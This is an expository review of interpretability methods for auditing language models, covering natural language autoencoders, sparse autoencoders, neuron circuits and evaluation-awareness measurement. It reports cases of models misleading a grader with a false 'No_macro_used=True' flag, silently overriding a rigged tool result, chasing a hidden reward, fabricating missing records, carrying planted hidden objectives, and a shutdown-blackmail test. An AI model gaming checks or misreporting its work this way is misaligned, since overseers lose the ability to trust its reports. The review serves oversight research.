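### Three cases from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in pre-release audits, and in several cases they checked a description by other means. These checks vary widely in how much they establish.

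Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript the model replied in Russian to a user who had written only in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each transcript, the language the model later switched to kept coming up long before the switch, and other foreign languages hardly came up at all. An NLA that merely tended to make up mentions of foreign languages would not have produced the right one each time.

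In the NLA's descriptions, the model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated. They later found such examples, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the NLA. Retraining without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the language switching.

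In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and was using that stored answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. That feature also contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. This is good evidence for the account of where the number came from.

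The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The graph only traces numbers, so it can't show whether the model intended to deceive. Intent is also harder to judge because the system prompt included a security rule that users couldn't see tool outputs. In the similar case that Gurnee and colleagues examined with the Jacobian lens, the word "secret" appeared just after the wrong tool result. If their prompt contained the same rule, "secret" may refer to the rule rather than to any concealment by the model.

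The last case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used a macro anyway and set the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The NLA's descriptions added a motive that the model didn't mention in its output. According to them, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it.

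To test whether NLAs can pick up unspoken reasoning about grading, the researchers switched to Opus 4.6 and a simpler task. They asked the model for a random odd number, while a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did.

They then edited the descriptions, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gives a direction for steering:

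Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Adding Δ to the activation at a single token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the word "odd". Applying the same technique to a rhyming couplet, with "rabbit" changed to "mouse", changed the rhyme about half the time.

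Šekrst and Geld accept that the steered state influences the model's choice, but question whether it is a belief about the reward, because a representation of the instructions would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour also depended on the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. It is indirect evidence about what Mythos Preview intended with its variable.

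### Checking claims against the text

An instrument confabulates when it produces a fluent statement that the activation does not support. Nobody can compare a sentence with an activation directly, so researchers compare the sentence with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each description. Haiku then judged how specific each claim was and whether the passage supported it. The researchers describe the rate of false claims as substantial and found that it stayed roughly flat throughout training.

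In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims.

One passage explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the passage as giving someone's real name, but it offered three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about a passage's theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Even false claims were usually related to the passage.

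These rates don't quite measure confabulation, because a claim can be false about the text but true of the activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. A model reading about Korean records could easily have represented it. Likewise, a claim that Lek and colleagues count as "unsupported" may be one that the text neither confirms nor contradicts.

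Descriptions with this many unsupported claims still carry a lot of information. Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the description and asked it to pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates. It chose correctly at least 96% of the time with every released NLA. An overseer can therefore learn what kind of text the model was processing, even from a description that gets most details wrong.

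Repetition helps identify the more reliable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim about the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This is probably because invented details vary from one description to the next, as the three names did, while details the activations really contain recur. But the ten descriptions aren't independent. One verbalizer produces them all from similar activations, so it could repeat a mistake in every one.

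### Why the reconstructor is a weak checker

In principle the reconstructor could do this checking, because deleting a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should do little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one, and both trends were too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim.

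Denamganaï tested this more directly. He gave the reconstructor an NLA's own description and alternatives to it, and checked which produced the reconstruction closest to the true activation. The NLA's description did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than copies with one changed claim only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This test used just 35 conversations, too few to distinguish that result from chance.

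Denamganaï changed "trademark" to "copyright" in one description, which made one claim false and left the rest alone. Such changes increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, and swapping in the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Rewording a true description therefore increases the error more than making one of its claims false. This means training puts heavy pressure on the verbalizer to get the subject right and almost none to get a particular name right, which fits the difference in accuracy between themes and specifics.

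Denamganaï's test treats the NLA's own description as true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If many of the claims Denamganaï altered were already wrong, replacing them with other errors shouldn't have made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor may be better at checking claims than 60.2% suggests.

### Claims about what the model is thinking

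All these checks concern claims about the input. An overseer who has the transcript can already see whether a passage mentions trademarks. The overseer wants an NLA for claims about the model's thinking, such as that it suspects a test or means to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on confabulation don't extend to these claims.

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't show that such claims are true, even in principle. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the activation, in which case the score would be the same if the second part were missing or false. If the second part does affect the score, it does so by changing the reconstruction,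 which can happen whether or not that part is true.

Šekrst and Geld also object to how Anthropic presented the method. The public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it warns that descriptions can be wrong about the model's reasoning and advises readers to look for themes and confirm findings by independent methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where people need it least. Researchers could confirm the language-switching story from training data, but nobody has an independent record of a hidden objective outside deliberately built test models.

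Their argument is sound as far as the reconstruction score goes, but claims about the model's thinking could still be right, and some can be tested. Bazzani and Mossing showed a small Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, and then one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose a wrong answer, they removed the mark and asked again, to see whether the mark had caused the error. They then had a judge try to work this out from NLA descriptions. Performance rose early in training, but neither further training nor any of their changes to the method improved it after that. They suspect that activations hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

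Another of their tests gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where the model invented the missing information without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from the invented passages sometimes included phrases like "mock license records", and only about 1% of honest transcripts set off a false alarm. These results are encouraging, but they varied widely between training runs. The word "mock", like "fake" in a J-lens reading, may also describe only the records.

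### Training for fewer false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected further training to reduce confabulation, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but it stayed flat in their runs. When Lek and colleagues applied the same training method to three open models, confabulation increased as the FVE improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which could explain why their results differed.

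Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single prediction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description narrows it to east or west. This is informative, but east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best prediction is no better than it was without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Ruling out north and south helps with this, so the verbalizer gets a reward.

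The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or failed to support.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun of the recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those of the rerun. Most of their claims still lacked support.

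Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding an accuracy score to the verbalizer's reward. A language model scored each description against the passage and likely continuations of it. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For example, a standard NLA wrongly named a student group and a university, while the new one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

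The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims it couldn't check, such as claims about the model's inner state. This training therefore doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for describing that state more accurately.

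## How much of a model can these instruments read?

Nobody has a list of everything a model represents, so it is hard to say what share of it an instrument covers. After extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all, according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) reports that those millions came from a single layer. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

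Researchers therefore measure coverage indirectly. They check how closely a reconstruction matches the activation, how well the model still works when the reconstruction replaces it, how many of the model's parts have a known meaning, or how much of one behaviour a small set of parts can produce. An instrument can score well on one measure and badly on another, so an overseer who hears that a method reads "70% of a model" needs to know which measure the figure comes from.

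### Variance explained

The fraction of variance explained (FVE), the usual score for NLAs, compares the error of a reconstructed activation with the error of always guessing the average activation. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead, which is 1 − FVE. Both scores weight each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how later layers use it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1, and later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that gets the first number exactly right and always guesses the average for the second has an FVE of 0.99, but contains none of the information that later layers use.

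For small errors, the change in any output score *s* is roughly

Δ*s* ≈ *g* · (*ĥ* − *h*)

where *g* lists how fast *s* changes with each number in the activation. A large error perpendicular to *g* does no harm, while a small error along *g* can change the answer.

The J-space is close to a real example of this. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, but when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it, what the model reported changed far more than when they swapped the remainder.

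NLAs show the opposite pattern. In the Claude models they explain 60 to 80% of the variance, and they still make many false claims.

The two percentages aren't on the same scale. Gurnee and colleagues counted only what the J-space explains beyond random directions, while an NLA is scored against the average activation. Even if they were on the same scale, an overseer couldn't tell from either percentage whether the instrument reads the part that matters for a given behaviour.

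### Sparse autoencoders and the loss they cause

Anthropic found its millions of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

The first step computes a strength for every feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The second adds up the features' directions *d*₁ to *dₙ* in proportion to those strengths. These directions make up the dictionary, which usually has many times more entries than the activation has numbers. Training adjusts the matrix *W*, the offsets *b* and *c*, and the dictionary itself to minimise

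loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*)

The squared term penalises a poor copy, and the λ term penalises the use of features, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ makes the sums shorter and easier to read but the copy worse. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

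The leftover *h* − *ĥ* is the reconstruction error, and no feature label applies to it. To see how much the model depended on it, researchers put *ĥ* in place of *h*, let the later layers run, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. Here *L* is the prediction loss, which is lower for better predictions:

loss recovered = (*L*removed − *L*reconstructed) / (*L*removed − *L*original)

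*L*removed is the loss when zeros or an average replace the activation. This score corrects the main fault of variance explained, because errors that don't affect later layers no longer count. But removing a whole activation damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 originally, 10 with the activation removed and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, although the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than it did originally.

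The score is also an average over ordinary text. If a model does something dangerous at one token in 100,000, and the reconstruction raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by 0.00005. An SAE could erase the behaviour without visibly changing its score.

### The record of SAEs

Hopes for SAEs were high in 2023 and 2024, but they fell as researchers tried to use them. One problem was that the dictionary an SAE learns depends on the random numbers it starts from. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn partly different features, even when they reconstruct the activations about equally well. Many different sums of features give nearly the same activation, so researchers can't tell from the reconstruction score which dictionary is the model's own. A feature that appears under only one seed may be an artefact, or it may be a real concept that the other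 dictionary divides into features differently.

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. A larger one may replace a single feature for dogs with several for breeds, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for dogs does not activate on poodles because "poodle" has its own feature. The labels are also less exact than they looked at first. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature researchers had labelled "God" that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection at all.

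Feature maps were also disappointing in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten, they generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which methods trained on labelled examples often beat SAEs. This is not very surprising, because a probe for lying learns from examples of lying, while an SAE learns its features without being trained for any particular use.

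A more basic problem is that SAEs can find apparently interpretable features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is probably because the input text has structure that survives the random layers. The usual aggregate scores don't reliably distinguish these features from ones that reflect something the model learned.

Researchers still use SAEs. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists them for models including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen and the open Olmo 3. But fewer people now expect one SAE to explain a whole model. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire predicts that different parts of a network will need different tools. An SAE remains useful when an overseer doesn't know which concept to look for, since a probe can only find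 what someone has trained it to find.

### Searching what the dictionary leaves out

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) search the reconstruction error, which is normally a nuisance. They train one dictionary on several models that researchers have already studied, then look in a new model for whatever that dictionary fails to explain.

Their atlas is an SAE that takes in the activations of four models reading the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths, *z*. Each model *i* has its own decoder *Dᵢ*, which turns *z* back into that model's activation:

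*z* = *E*(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄)

*ĥᵢ* = *Dᵢz*

To audit a fifth model, Wu and Che freeze the atlas and fit one new decoder, *D*★. The residual is what this decoder can't account for:

*r* = *h*★ − *D*★*z*

The fifth model's activation isn't used to compute *z*. So *D*★*z* is a guess at what the fifth model computes, based on what four other models computed from the same text, and *r* is whatever that guess misses. Wu and Che then train a second SAE on *r* to sort it into features.

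They used five openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and read the residual stream 60% of the way through. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 features, so that both models could serve as new arrivals. The figures for the atlas without Mistral show how variance and loss can disagree:

| Model | Variance explained | Rise in loss with the reconstruction |
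|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B (new arrival) | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The atlas explains more variance in Llama than in the other three models used to train it, but it also harms Llama's predictions the most. In Qwen, it leaves more than half the variance unexplained but harms predictions only a third as much as in Llama. Wu and Che found that a few dimensions with extremely large values were the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. Errors in those dimensions would add heavily to the unexplained variance, but Qwen's later layers may not depend on their exact values.

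To test the method, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives by adding small sets of extra weights. The three objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to advocate Ptolemy's epicycles, and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In six runs, three with each model, the SAE trained on the residual ranked the planted objective's feature first. Intervening on the residual channel while the model was running then reduced the objective's rate to zero for all three objectives in both models, and matched harmless controls stayed at zero.

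For comparison, they also trained two conventional tools on Mistral, an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder (a dictionary shared between two models). Neither recovered the planted objective as its top feature. They made no such comparison for Qwen, so the evidence that the atlas improves on other tools comes from one model.

The planted objectives were also easy to find in some ways. Each had one distinctive subject that rarely appears in ordinary text, and the small add-on had little capacity to spread it across the network. An aim that develops over a long training run might be hard to distinguish from concepts the other models share.

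Not everything in the residual is peculiar to the new model. The atlas leaves between 32% and 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models used to train it, so much of Mistral's 59% is probably ordinary reconstruction error. The residual can also miss a bad trait, which may matter more to an overseer. If all four reference models share the trait, the atlas will learn it as a normal feature, and the new model's version won't stand out.

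Qwen had no planted answer to find. It fitted poorly as a new arrival, with only 27% of the variance explained and a rise in loss of 1.04. In the residual, Wu and Che found a group of features tied to text about emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give individual rights less weight. Steering along these features changed how often Qwen refused political prompts and used law-and-order framing, but didn't change its responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che treat this as a finding about Qwen relative to these four models and these prompts, and a different reference panel might well reveal different features.

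### Circuits made of neurons

An overseer can avoid reconstruction error by reading the model's own components. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP computes several thousand numbers, called neurons, and combines them to produce its output. A full record of the neurons reproduces that output exactly, so its FVE is 1 and using it in place of the original doesn't reduce the model's performance. It remains an open question which neurons matter and what they mean.

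Researchers had mostly given up on neurons as a unit of analysis because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things and explaining a behaviour seemed to take too many of them. Arora and colleagues questioned the second reason. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of neurons that produce a behaviour almost by themselves.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The measure *m* is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they hold every neuron outside it at its average value and see how much of the preference survives. With *M* for the intact model and ∅ for the model with all its neurons held at their averages, and each *m* averaged over the test sentences,

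faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

completeness = (*m*(all but *C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the whole preference unaided. Its completeness is 0, and lower is better, because this formula measures how much of the preference remains when the circuit is held at its average. A circuit with high faithfulness and high completeness would be sufficient but not necessary, since the rest of the network could produce the preference without it.

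Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by estimating each one's contribution, which is how much its value changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, multiplied by how strongly the preference responds to that value. Earlier work had underrated neurons, partly because it measured the MLP's output after the mixing step. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better way of estimating contributions, closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four versions of the task.

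The SAE circuits had a small advantage in this comparison because Arora and colleagues followed the usual practice of letting a circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error when that error contributed enough. An SAE circuit can therefore score well even when some of its computation goes through the error, which nobody can read.

A faithfulness near 1 applies only to one preference between two verbs, in templated sentences, with 40 test pairs for each version of the task. The attention blocks aren't among the parts held at their averages, so the score doesn't measure how they bring the subject's number to the verb. Knowing which 200 neurons matter also doesn't explain what each of them does. Arora and colleagues made more progress on this with questions that require going from a city to its state and then to that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such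 as working out the state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

### How many neurons have a meaning?

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well someone relying on it could predict when the neuron would be active. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that most explanations scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, reached 0.8. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower threshold and reports that the explanations captured more than half the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That count is probably the source of the figure people now quote for 2023.

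Coverage measured by counting labels can just as easily reach 100%. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They say the descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures, but a neuron can have a description without anybody understanding it.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, revived the question on 15 October 2026 with an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's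 shell.

Cammarata thinks that when a neuron responds to several things, they are usually offshoots of one another. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that at first responded to "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron fired on "pr", on Bengali text and on encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.

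With the help of current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, on the basis of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is easy to work out:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

95% interval = 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.0205 ≈ 0.66 to 0.74

If the sample was random and the judgements were right, between about 203,000 and 227,000 of the 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. This interval accounts only for sampling error. If one in ten of the neurons judged to have one main meaning didn't, the true share would be 63%, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal the mistake. The sample also provides little information about small groups of neurons. If a behaviour in GPT-2 XL involved only 200 neurons, as verb agreement does in Llama, there would be a 72% chance that the sample of 500 included none of them.

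The 1.7% and 70% figures for understood neurons come from different tests, so they don't show a simple rise. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, counts neurons for which a short explanation predicts most of the variation, while the newer 70% figure counts neurons in which a person with good tools can recognise one main meaning. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first, for instance if its meaning is clear at high values but its many weak activations follow no obvious pattern. thezvi makes the same point about Cammarata's estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can go above or below zero, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

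How much of a model these instruments can read depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks a neuron's activity into separate conditions and groups the similar ones. Without its refinement step, the system found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata might call a neuron with five groups one idea with four offshoots. His cat and car neuron raises the same question because it does still detect both cats and cars, as a 30 October revision of the essay makes clear. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the revision.

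A unifying concept is also easy to invent after the fact, because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. The V shape is convincing because it predicts responses to new images, including which ones the neuron should ignore. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. Until it appears, outsiders can't tell how many of the 70% passed a similar test.

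Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks its definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

His other objection would stand even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Neurons act together, and the effect of a combination may not be apparent from its parts. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, and the largest current models have millions of neurons, so nobody could check the combinations one by one.

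Cammarata tentatively suggests that explaining one neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so he expects a nearly complete map to be easier to trust than a few isolated readings. He also doubts that anyone can pick "deception" out of a network directly, because it probably consists of many smaller parts. He may be right, but nobody has yet made a nearly complete map that could test his prediction.

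Arora and colleagues' method for finding circuits covers less of a model. It identifies the neurons that act together to produce a particular output, without checking every possible combination. Because it traces back from the output, an overseer can use it on a dangerous behaviour only after finding a prompt that brings the behaviour out.

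## How can a reading be checked when the model's true state cannot be observed?

When an NLA gets a name in a passage wrong, researchers can find the mistake by checking the passage. They can't do this when the NLA's description implies that the model suspects a test, because there is no record of the model's suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. They concede that they have no ground truth to check their readings against.

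It isn't obvious what the ground truth would be. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. On this view, some questions about a belief may have no answer. Someone who left a keycard at home believes that it is at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. If a belief consists in how a system responds across situations, researchers can also test a reading indirectly by changing the situation.

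Four indirect checks stand in for the missing ground truth:

1. Readings differ between groups of inputs that ought to differ, such as safety tests and real conversations. This rules out an instrument that produces "test" at a fixed rate whatever the model is processing.
2. Readings change when someone changes the input in a way that ought to matter, for instance by making a test more realistic. The task stays the same, so this rules out the possibility that the two groups merely covered different subjects.
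3. Behaviour changes when someone alters the state that the instrument reads. This rules out information that is present in the activation but idle.
4. Instruments that work in different ways agree. This rules out the quirks of any one instrument, unless they share a flaw.

### Groups that differ in more than one way

Comparing groups is the easiest of these checks to run and to misread. Probes for evaluation awareness usually contrast prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that a great many prompts announce a test, and that the method has no rule for choosing among them. In every model family in the study, larger models scored higher or lower than smaller ones depending on the wording. A researcher could therefore make awareness appear to rise or fall with size by picking the prompts.

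The same paper describes a direction built to carry no information about evaluation. It still recovered much of each published score, because a prompt's surface form largely predicts which group the prompt belongs to.

Heidari and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by matching their training prompts, and they evaluated the probe on four separate datasets. But their 16 pairs still represent one choice of wording. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a stronger design that varies format and context independently, so a probe that responds only to format can't separate the contexts.

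### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. The test tells the model that Kyle is about to shut it down and lets it discover that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

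To turn such phrases into a rate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They ran the NLA on each token and had a language model grade the descriptions. If the grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as showing it.

The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe the task. It counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as awareness and "Indian chemistry exam format" as no awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

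It also counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known benchmark of hard science questions). That is more debatable, because a model might recognise the style of GPQA in a student's question without concluding that anyone is testing it.

For comparison, the researchers used transcripts from real use, including 50 from Anthropic staff working with its coding tool, Claude Code. The method flagged 2 of those 50, or 4%. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it was being tested. The blackmail test was the only one where the model said so more than 5% of the time.

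### What the "any of 50" rule does to the numbers

Suppose that each description has the same chance *p* of a false flag, and that errors are independent. Then

share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

If this share is 0.04,

*p* = 1 − 0.96^(1/50) ≈ 0.0008

so a 4% rate for transcripts corresponds to about 0.08% for single descriptions, or one in 1,200. The table shows how quickly the rule magnifies small rates.

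| Descriptions flagged | Transcripts flagged, 50 tokens each | Transcripts flagged, 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 78% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% |

The grader's 97% agreement alone therefore couldn't support the measurement. If the remaining 3% were all false alarms, and the grader made them as often on ordinary transcripts, it would flag 78% of those transcripts. The Claude Code result is the evidence that false alarms are much rarer than that.

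The rule also makes rates hard to compare. A study that sampled 100 tokens would report higher rates for the same model. Response length also affects the rate, because 50 tokens cover a smaller share of a longer response. If the only sign of awareness is a 50-token passage in a response of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

Something like this seems to have happened on the blackmail test, where the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own statements did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since the model's remark about a test is a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But they also found that descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention awareness, which sampling can't explain.

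The independence assumption is also doubtful. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the errors probably cluster in transcripts on that subject instead of falling at random. With only 2 of 50 transcripts flagged, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

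### Changing the prompt and changing the state

A more realistic prompt should make a model less suspicious, so the researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a GPQA question about which of four lettered compounds matches some laboratory data became a request from a chemist who had just made the compound and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

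This removes the difference in subject between tests and real conversations, but not the difference in format. The rewritten question has no lettered options, so the NLA is less likely to write "GPQA-style", a phrase that the grader counts as awareness, and this could account for some of the fall. An edit that kept the exam format and changed only the evidence of a test would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the evidence.

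The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations at every layer. The vector was the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "testing" raised the share of flagged transcripts and steering away lowered it.

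The increase is weak evidence, since the NLA was picking up a direction the researchers had put into the activations. The decrease is more informative because it means the flags had depended on something already in the activations. On three other evaluations, stronger steering away from "testing" steadily reduced both the NLA's flags and the model's own remarks about tests. The direction therefore affects the model's writing as well as the NLA's readings.

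Agreement between instruments is the weakest part of the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that SAE features generally support the claims in their NLAs' output, but those claims are often more specific than the features, so the agreement is hard to measure. The Jacobian lens also finds words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail scenario, but that result comes from a different model, Sonnet 4.5.

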